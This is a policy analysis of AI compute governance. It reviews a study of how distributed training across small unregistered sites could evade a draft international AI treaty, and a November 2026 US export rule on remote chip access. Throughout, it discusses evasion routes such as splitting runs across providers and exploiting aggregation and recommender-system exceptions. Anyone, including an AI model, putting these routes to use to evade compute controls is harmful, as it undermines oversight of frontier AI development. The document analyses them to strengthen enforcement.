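The draft treaty would forbid small sites from training a model together, but inspectors would struggle to detect this if the sites used ordinary internet connections. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), Robi Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft, estimates the cost of such a run and examines which measures would make it harder. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the study among the papers at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

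Rahman finds that someone could break the treaty's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware divided between two unregistered sites. Reaching the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion. The evidence for the low figure is much better than for the high one. Unfortunately, most countermeasures work best against the expensive operations.

### Two years with 16 chips per site

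The developer in Rahman's scenario has plenty of money and wants to train a large model without registering any hardware. Each of its sites stays within the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The sites communicate over internet connections of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and the authorities are looking for the sites.

Rahman allows the run 740 days. When chips and methods improve quickly, a very long run makes no sense, because a rival who starts later with better ones will overtake it. He uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest sensible run:

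T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%. The sum is then 0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030 = 0.493, so T is about two years.

That horizon suits the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but it suits the European threshold of 10^25 and the Californian one of 10^26 less well, because neither law comes with a register of small clusters or a slowdown in AI research. A developer who wanted to ignore those laws today could use one large cluster and not disclose the model. They would also want to finish within months, and doing two years' work in four and a half months takes at least five times as much hardware.

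Rahman's claim that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins does not hold for the cheapest setups in his results. These only just reach their targets in 740 days and would do about a quarter of the work in six months. To finish in six months, a developer would need at least four times as many sites, which would bring the cost of 10^24 FLOP to around $6 million.

### From raw operations to a finished model

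Rahman's simulator starts with the operations the chips perform and applies two discounts:

quality-adjusted compute = operations performed × η × χ.

The first discount, η, covers what the developer loses by dispersing the hardware. When sites exchange updates infrequently, their copies of the model drift apart, which wastes 2% to 10% of the computing. Compressing the updates wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies wastes between 10% and 85%, depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. If a model is too big for one site, several sites must share each copy and pass intermediate results over the internet, which adds a further loss.

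The second discount, χ, accounts for training a model of the wrong size. Any amount of computing has a best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data. A small site can't hold a large model, so a developer with many sites ends up training a model that is too small on more and more data. The model still improves, but less than a larger one would have.

At 40% utilisation and the 8-bit speed, for example, 34 sites with 16 chips each perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in 740 days. Multiplying by an η of 0.37 gives 1.0 × 10^25, the computing a single cluster would need to produce the same model. Multiplying again by a χ of 0.625 gives 6.4 × 10^24, what a single cluster would need for an equally good model of the right size. Rahman thinks χ discounts too much in mild cases, because developers often choose a smaller model to make it cheaper to run.

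### What each threshold would cost

| Equivalent run in one cluster, FLOP | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The prices include chips, servers and networking equipment, but not buildings, electricity or staff.

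Raising a split training run from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies its cost by about 120 but its quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3. The 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s, or about 60% of the operating capacity RAND counts in Europe at the start of 2026 (123,000 H100-equivalents). In one cluster, at 40% utilisation and the 8-bit speed, those chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than three weeks. Spread over thousands of sites, they would need two years, because the sites have to share copies of the model and the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

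Rahman estimates that splitting a 10^25 FLOP run costs about three times as much as doing it in one place. At his prices, a single cluster could complete 10^26 FLOP in two years with about $100 million of hardware, so splitting a run of that size costs about 38 times as much.

The developer would not get a frontier model for the money. The quality-adjusted figure in the last row, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, matches Epoch AI's estimate of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Rahman concludes that dispersed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier, but his results don't support this.

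Rahman describes $3.8 billion as the cost of evading California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the law counts all operations performed, while his target counts only those left after the first discount. One of his smaller setups, with 101 sites and $91 million of hardware, already performs about 8 × 10^25 operations. Roughly 125 such sites, costing about $113 million, would pass 10^26 by the legal count. The resulting model would probably be no better than one trained on a single cluster with less than 10^25 operations. A regulator who finds a split run should therefore not assume that its model is as capable as others trained with the same number of operations.

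### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody has carried out a run like the larger ones in the table. Rahman fitted the main discounts to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. To show how much this could matter where sites share copies of a model, he makes more cautious assumptions about one source of loss, which reduce the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site operation by 49%. The formula behind χ comes from models trained with at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman acknowledges that it could be wrong in either direction.

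Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, provides a partial check on Rahman's simulator. The simulator had assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold, which was too cautious. Rahman raised the default to 150 after the Covenant team reported 146-fold compression with little loss of quality, but because he used this run to adjust the settings, it can't also test them. Using the lower figure of 73-fold, for 16-bit updates, would hardly change the price. Halving the compression has about the same effect as halving the bandwidth, and at average Chinese connection speeds, with uploads at 47 Mbit/s, the estimate for 10^25 rises only from $31 million to $34 million.

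Data is a bigger problem. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good text to avoid repeating any, and says that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens. But the standard formula, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 235 trillion for the model in the last row, which has 180 billion parameters and takes 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The same formula gives about 16 trillion for Llama 3.1. The developer would have to repeat data many times, so the model would be worse than the table implies.

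The estimate for 10^24 FLOP holds up despite all this. It involves two sites training a model slightly larger than Covenant-72B, with roughly three times as much computing as Covenant-72B used. If the losses from dispersal were twice what Rahman assumes, a third site would make up the difference. The estimate for 10^25 is less certain, but 34 sites is not far beyond the 20 that contributed to Covenant-72B at once, and many companies could afford it even at three times the price. For 10^26, it seems safe to conclude only that splitting a run so finely costs billions of dollars and produces a mediocre model.

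### Counting memory as well as speed

The draft treaty of November 2025 originally measured clusters by computing power alone. This left a gap, because chips differ in how much memory they have for their speed. An older chip may have the same 80 gigabytes of memory as an H100 but less than a third of its speed. A site could hold about three times as many of these chips without passing the limit, giving it about 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s.

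That memory is useful to someone who splits a run because it lets each site train a larger model. Chips have to store the parameters along with their updates and running averages, which together take about 14 bytes per parameter in Rahman's setups. A site with 1,280 gigabytes can therefore train a model with about 91 billion parameters, while the memory-rich site can train one with about 240 billion. Larger models allow a better match between model size and the amount of data, and reduce the need to spread one copy of the model across several sites.

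MIRI's April 2026 blog post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced that the treaty's definition would also include the limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. According to Rahman's study, the change forces an evader to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about 50%, from $31 million to roughly $46 million. The blog post had said the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model.

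The new limit raises costs only in the middle of the range, so MIRI overstates its effect when it says that the change "closes the distributed training loophole". Rahman's cheapest way to reach 10^24 FLOP uses two sites with 16 H100s each. Each site has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the limit doesn't affect it, and breaking the treaty's own ban still costs $1.6 million. Rahman's setup for 10^26 FLOP also consists of H100 sites, which the limit doesn't affect either.

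Rahman expects the limit to place little burden on other owners, because a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes and most covered sites would have at least 17 AI chips. The figure of 17 is right for the H100, but some newer chips have 144 gigabytes each, and nine of those exceed the limit. The amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", whereas the study proposes to count only high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. The study's version would miss designs such as Groq's, which keep the data on the chip itself.

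Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough to deal with split training. If it isn't, he suggests an even lower limit on unregistered clusters, monitoring by internet providers, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Lowering the limit would at least affect the two-site case, but it would also require many more small owners to register.

### Countermeasures against companies and states

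Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against states and against everyone else. The ratings are his own judgement, not results from the simulator:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
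| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | medium | medium | low |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low |

He recommends the last four. He also discusses financial records but does not rate them.

Bandwidth caps would hurt an evader badly if anyone could enforce them. Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 Mbit/s, $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. But US connections average 310 Mbit/s for downloads and 57 Mbit/s for uploads, so a useful cap would cut everyone's internet speed to a fraction of what it is now. A government could not cap only the suspicious sites, because it wouldn't know which they were. (The limits that the draft treaty would place on links inside declared data centres are a different matter, since inspectors know where those are.)

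Traffic monitoring fails because the sites exchange little data and encryption hides the content. Each site in the 10^25 example sends and receives less than 40 Mbit/s, and an internet provider would see only how much data moved and where it went next.

The other measures depend on the size of the operation. An evader at the 10^26 level needs thousands of sites, billions of dollars and a large staff, while one at 10^24 needs only two rooms and 32 chips.

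### Registries and location checks

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and every transfer until the chip is scrapped. One advantage against split training is that dispersed hardware is inefficient, so an evader has to keep more chips unregistered. But the registry would have to be almost complete. If it covered 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, the 20,200 missing chips would be enough for 37 operations the size of the 10^25 example, which uses 544 chips. The same registry would probably stop the 10^26 operation, which uses 75,000.

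Governments could track new chips from the factory, but older chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI, which has traced most of the world's AI chips to their owners, has identified the buildings for only 15%. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Old and new chips can also work on the same run, so an unregistered chip stays useful for years.

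Location checks would show whether a registry's entries are still accurate. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip no more than 100 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and rates software of this kind as achievable in the near term.

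Location verification is much better at catching smugglers than at catching split clusters. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but not whether 500 chips in one city are in one hall or thirty offices. To link the offices to each other, an official would need the registry's records of who owns and uses the chips.

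Rahman wrote in May that such mechanisms did not exist on current hardware, but part of this is now out of date. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

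TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's total. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. It has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to customers who refuse. For now the scheme usefully covers companies that want to stay on good terms with their supplier, but it leaves out anyone who bought chips second-hand.

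Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass that bill, as they have every year for half a century.

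How much the act would achieve depends on what the department chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, statements from the companies, and signals from the chip. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia's own software now makes the trade association's objection hard to defend.

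Under the committee's March text, the department would have up to a year to act and could require only techniques that were feasible when the act became law. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text describes audits as "periodic", which doesn't guarantee that they come as a surprise. The criticism is fair, and the department could address it in its regulations. A bigger limitation for split training is that the act deals with exports, so it would do nothing about chips that a US company bought at home and spread over thirty American offices.

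### Whistleblowers, purchase records and inspections

The more sites an evader runs, the more people could report the operation. Whistleblower programmes also work on chips already in use, without hardware changes. Rahman rates these programmes high against companies and low against states, because a worker inside a foreign government's secret project has little protection and no easy way to collect a reward. The high rating makes sense for an operation with hundreds of sites, but a few loyal employees could run one with two sites.

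The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a programme at the US Bureau of Industry and Security to pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) notes that this applies only to enforcement actions of more than $1 million. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bureau would have 120 days to open a secure reporting site and 60 days to begin investigating a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass workers who lawfully reported a violation.

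The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026 (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*). A House committee had approved its own version in April by 43 votes to 1 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). But the bill was not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders cleared for the defence package in December.

Like the Chip Security Act, it concerns illegal exports, so an employee who revealed that a company was secretly training a large model on legally bought chips could not claim a reward. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs, which would cover such cases at little cost. The programme would first need a law that made such runs illegal.

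Purchase records are most useful for detecting the largest split clusters. An order for $441 million of AI hardware, the estimate for a model on the scale of Llama 3.1, attracts attention however the buyer divides it, and investigators already know how to look for split payments. But the 34 sites in the 10^25 example cost about $900,000 each, an ordinary purchase for a medium-sized company. One customer's yearly exemption under the AI Diffusion Rule would have covered all 544 chips three times over.

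Even very large buyers can be difficult to investigate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer that was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months on the case before it went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added the company to its list of restricted buyers only in November 2026.

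Short-notice inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as ready to use, though labour-intensive. Rahman cites US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites as a precedent. He expects evidence from one site to lead investigators to others. If each visit revealed only one site, inspectors would need 235 years to visit 4,706 sites at the draft treaty's maximum of 20 inspections a year in any one country. He recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because a modern training run can continue after losing a few of them. Inspections depend on the registry, the purchase records and the informants to give inspectors a reason to visit the first site.

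### Malaysia's disclosure plan

A registry also needs the cooperation of countries that host large numbers of chips, but their governments may know little about who buys or uses them. Malaysia has required permits to send US-made AI chips out of the country since July 2025, but it requires no licence to bring them in. Data centres there also don't have to name their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips". The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked Washington for the buyers' names.

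Johari announced in November that Malaysia's planned law would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects had begun operating. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Nobody could work out a site's total computing power without knowing the chip models. If serial numbers weren't required, a company could report the same chips at two sites, or replace missing chips before anyone counted them. Electricity use is a rough check at best, since very different numbers of chips can draw the same power.

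The government expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that operators would have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. Those declarations are enough to check whether restricted chips have left the country, but not to apply a rule based on total computing power, because a site with 10,000 controlled chips and 10,000 others would declare only half of its chips. A company that rents out space and power may not know who uses the machines in its building, so even a complete count of chips would not show which sites were working for the same customer.

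## November 2026: a US rule that adds up linked data centres

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence if they know their advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold applies to the total from one data centre or several "linked" ones, whereas the 2023 executive order applied to each data centre separately.

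*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* targets the renting of advanced chips. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, so many rented them in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, as BIS (2026) acknowledged. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS had considered public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The same document formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

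### Who needs a licence

National Law Review (2026) describes the test in the new section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips and servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

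The licence requirement continues after the sale. The bureau treats a change of use as a transfer within the country, even if no machine moves. A Malaysian operator that lawfully bought chips for local customers would therefore need a licence before giving a Chinese company access to computing power above the limit. The requirement applies to whoever holds the equipment, even if they had no part in the original export, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's briefing *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

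This rule counts the computing power that restricted companies can access, whereas the executive order counted machines. A site with 100,000 H100s can serve German customers without a licence, and needs one only when more than 12 million TPP goes to restricted companies. But TPP measures speed, so the total does not depend on how long the access lasts. A Chinese customer that rents 10,000 H100s for one day is far above the limit and performs about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. One that rents 757 H100s for a year is just below the limit and performs about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 28 times as much.

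Access is also hard to measure in a shared pool. Suppose a customer may start jobs on any of 5,000 H100s but usually occupies 300. The total is well below the limit if the operator counts 300 chips, but far above it if the operator counts all 5,000. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that companies will have to devise their own way of measuring TPP across all their customers.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

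The bureau didn't convert its limit into hardware, but National Law Review did:

| Hardware | TPP per unit, roughly | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2.59 million | 5 |

Four of the GB200 racks come to about 10.4 million TPP, so a customer could rent four without triggering the rule, but not five.

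Dividing the limit of 12 million by 16 bits gives a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, a cluster performs 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a Chinese developer just below the limit could match that run in under four months. Matching Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would take about seven years. A developer below the limit can therefore train a useful model, but it can't keep up with the leading companies using only one such cluster.

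A site with 758 H100s draws about one megawatt, so satellite images are unlikely to reveal it. In May 2025 the bureau had told exporters to look out for data centres above 10 megawatts. The limit in this rule is a tenth of that size and applies only to certain customers, so enforcement has to depend on business records.

### What makes data centres "linked"

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes linked data centres as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the phrase "as a unified whole".

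The clearest case is a cloud company with three sites that sends each job to whichever site has free chips and keeps copies of customers' data at all three. If a Chinese customer has 300 H100s at each site, no site exceeds the limit, but together they provide about 14.2 million TPP and need a licence. The sites don't have to share a campus or a private cable, because the rule covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure" (quoted in National Law Review). The test depends on what the network allows the sites to do, not on a bandwidth threshold that an operator could avoid with a slightly slower line.

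Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) joins the three functions with "and", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer does, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) joins them with "or". If sites must perform all three, an operator could avoid having them counted together by giving up one function, such as copying data between them. If one is enough, only the words "as a unified whole" would keep two sites that just store each other's backups from counting as linked.

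They also differ on whether sites must actually operate together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer refers to a network that "enables" joint operation, which could link two sites that have never shared a job. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes sites connected so that they operate as a single pooled resource, which sounds more like actual use. The first reading is harder to evade, because an owner can't avoid having its sites counted together by pausing shared work before an inspection. It also covers far more sites, since most large cloud companies could pool their data centres.

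### Separate providers and one training run

A developer could also rent chips from several unrelated cloud companies and use low-communication training to combine them. The companies would have no agreement with each other and might not know they shared a customer. Only the customer's software would connect their machines, perhaps for a minute or two every half hour.

This probably would not make the data centres linked. The internet presumably counts as digital networking, and DiLoCo replicates data in a sense, because every site starts each round with the same parameters. The original method gives every site the same number of steps, but Decoupled DiLoCo adjusts to faster and slower sites, which resembles balancing workloads. With either method, no site uses another's chips, so it is hard to argue that they share resources. If the definition requires all three functions, the arrangement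 probably falls outside it. If one function is enough, the bureau could argue that the data centres are linked, but it would still have to show that facilities run by competitors operate as a unified whole.

Suppose four providers each rent 750 H100s to the same Chinese developer. Each provides about 11.9 million TPP, just below the limit, giving the developer 47.5 million in total. At 40% utilisation, the four clusters together would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 100 days. Splitting would cause much smaller losses than in Rahman's simulations of 16-chip sites, because 750 H100s have 60,000 gigabytes of memory and can hold a very large model. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 39 such providers, which would be much harder to arrange quietly.

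An older rule, section 744.23 from 2023, makes the scheme harder. The bureau now interprets it as requiring a licence when a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. According to WilmerHale and Holland & Knight, this test has no minimum size. A Chinese company that rents 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre would meet it, although 300 H100s come to less than 5 million TPP. To stay within the 50% limit, each provider in the example scheme would need a data centre with at least 1,500 H100s. The developer could still rent from ordinary cloud companies, but it couldn't set up a small, dedicated hall for each part of the run.

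Even if the bureau decided that separate providers were linked, a supplier would break the rule only if it knew about the arrangement. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, but a company that sells servers to one provider has little reason to suspect that another provider in a different country is working on the same job. The draft treaty's test of joint use would cover these sites more clearly, but it has the same problem of proof.

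### Adding up separate customers

The rule is also open to dispute when one data centre serves several restricted companies. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer write that it is not clear under the rule whether to add the two amounts together. Morrison Foerster list the method of aggregation among the main issues for companies to raise in their comments.

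The plural "companies" in the test suggests a combined total. That reading would also make the rule easier to enforce, since a developer couldn't multiply its allowance by renting through several firms with hidden common owners. But a provider would also need a licence to serve a hundred Chinese start-ups that each used one eight-chip server, because together they would use 800 H100s, even though none of them could train a large model. Katten's summary refers to a single company, and under that reading the provider could serve all hundred without a licence.

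If the bureau adopts the single-company reading, it should at least count companies with the same ultimate parent together. The rule's ownership checks could provide the information needed to do this.

### Checking the customer's customer

A supplier must obtain information about how the foreign data centre checks its customers, and be able to give it to the bureau. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to National Law Review, the bureau wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

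If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before making the sale. This is probably the most effective part of the rule, because a data centre that keeps no records of its customers' ownership becomes difficult to supply. Even operators outside US jurisdiction therefore have a commercial reason to keep these records.

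The restriction also covers indirect customers. The bureau counts access by an unrestricted company that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to a Chinese company. A Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client would trigger the licence requirement if the supplier knew about the arrangement. The provision of models is a very broad category. A European developer might use 5,000 H100s and sell its model to hundreds of customers, one of them a subsidiary of a Chinese company. It would make little sense to count all 5,000 chips as used for that subsidiary, and the bureau will need to explain how much of the computing counts.

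When a sale doesn't need a licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that later use above the limit would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An operator that changes how it uses its chips years later can't claim it didn't know about the requirement.

These checks go further towards identifying owners than the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, which covered foreign customers' identities. They also give a few suppliers information about many data centres. Nvidia or a large server maker could, in principle, notice the same Chinese customer renting 750 H100s at each of four data centres. But the duty applies to each sale separately, and a supplier has little reason to search its files for a pattern that would stop its own sales. The bureau could ask for the records and compare them itself.

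### Chips and places outside the total

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a site in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, expects the government to address this, and raises the possibility that Chinese developers will switch to renting in the United States in the meantime. US companies' data centres abroad are not exempt, according to WilmerHale.

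The rule also combines the two ways to define a data centre, since it adds up computing power but counts only certain categories of chip from the export list. As under the Diffusion Rule, about 5,070 of Nvidia's H20 chips add nothing to the legal total, although their combined TPP is 12 million. A group of 2,500 gaming chips, each with a TPP just below 4,800, also adds nothing. A Chinese customer could use such chips alongside 757 H100s and remain below the limit.

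This makes the rule easier to apply, because suppliers already classify their chips for export. It also keeps the existing incentive to design products just outside the category.

A data centre also needs no licence for chips that it provides only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that selects videos or products for each user, provided that the system does not generate new content and the exporter reports the arrangement. Data centres may claim this exception for much of the Chinese demand. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that a broad interpretation could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

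The bureau can't check this exception by counting chips, because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next. It would need to know what the chips were running. Tests that detect training wouldn't be enough, because using a language model to answer questions would also break the terms of the exception.

The total hardly matters for new equipment in five countries. Suppliers need a licence to send any quantity of covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, for any use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, suppliers report every month. A non-US cloud company in Malaysia therefore can't avoid a licence by splitting its order into small ones, as it could have under the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders.

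### How the limit compares

The table converts three cluster thresholds into H100s:

| Rule | Limit, in H100s | What the total covers | When separate data centres count together | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | about 101,000 at 16 bits, or 50,500 at 8 bits | machines in one cluster | never | report to the government |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 16 | chips in one cluster | same location, links totalling over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work | register and move to a declared facility |
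| US rule, November 2026 | about 758 | access by restricted companies | networks let them operate as a unified whole | obtain a licence |

The new limit is about 47 times the draft treaty's limit and less than a hundredth of the order's limit at 16 bits. The bureau can set a low limit because the rule covers a small group of customers. It expects about a hundred more licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. If the rule applied to everyone, a limit of 758 H100s would cover a great many ordinary companies.

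It is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that one customer could have bought each year under the Diffusion Rule's exemption, though that limit applied to new purchases and did not count chips the customer already rented.

### The dispute over legal authority

For years the bureau held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale infer that the bureau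 thought it needed a new law, and find it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

The bureau argues that it is regulating the hardware and the people who hold it. That argument looks strongest for new sales, since US export law already restricts how foreign buyers may use certain goods. It is weaker for a Malaysian company whose chips arrived two years ago, because the supposed transfer is the company signing up a new customer.

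The most disputed claim is the bureau's position that its 2023 control on exports "for an entity" in China has always covered a data centre whose main remote user is Chinese. The bureau advises companies that broke the control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its claims about past deployments "contestable". National Law Review points out that Chinese companies appeared able to rent such chips lawfully, and that in 2025 the bureau said it would not enforce AI model restrictions that would have limited such rentals. Penalising companies for relying on the bureau's published advice would be hard to justify, whatever a court decided about future sales.

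The transition is unclear too. The operator of a data centre that already provides a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must have obtained a licence, not just applied for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant", though WilmerHale think the bureau means the 12 million limit. They also note that the bureau doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. An operator that misses the date may "face future export restrictions", which matters most to companies that expect to keep buying US chips.

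### The effect on Chinese developers

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, they supply a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk describes these figures as illustrative. In its model, each additional 10% of rented computing power that the rule stops would set back China's frontier computing power at the end of 2028 by a little over a month. If the relationship is roughly linear, stopping half would set it back five to six months.

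The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would probably be shorter than this delay in computing power, since developers can learn from competitors' models and published methods. ChinaTalk's estimate also counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. If a developer moved its work to several 750-chip clusters and trained across them, the estimate would treat that computing power as lost, although the developer could still use much of it.

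But splitting could replace only a small part of the present supply. Renting 1.2 million H100s in lots of 757 would take nearly 1,600 separate arrangements. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Access at that scale almost certainly exceeds the limit, however the bureau defines linked data centres. The bigger risks to the rule are generous licensing, the recommender exception and intermediaries that conceal the real customer.

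Some deals fell through before the rule appeared. In early November, after US officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the bureau returned all the applications without action. Those chips would have roughly doubled China's rented supply.

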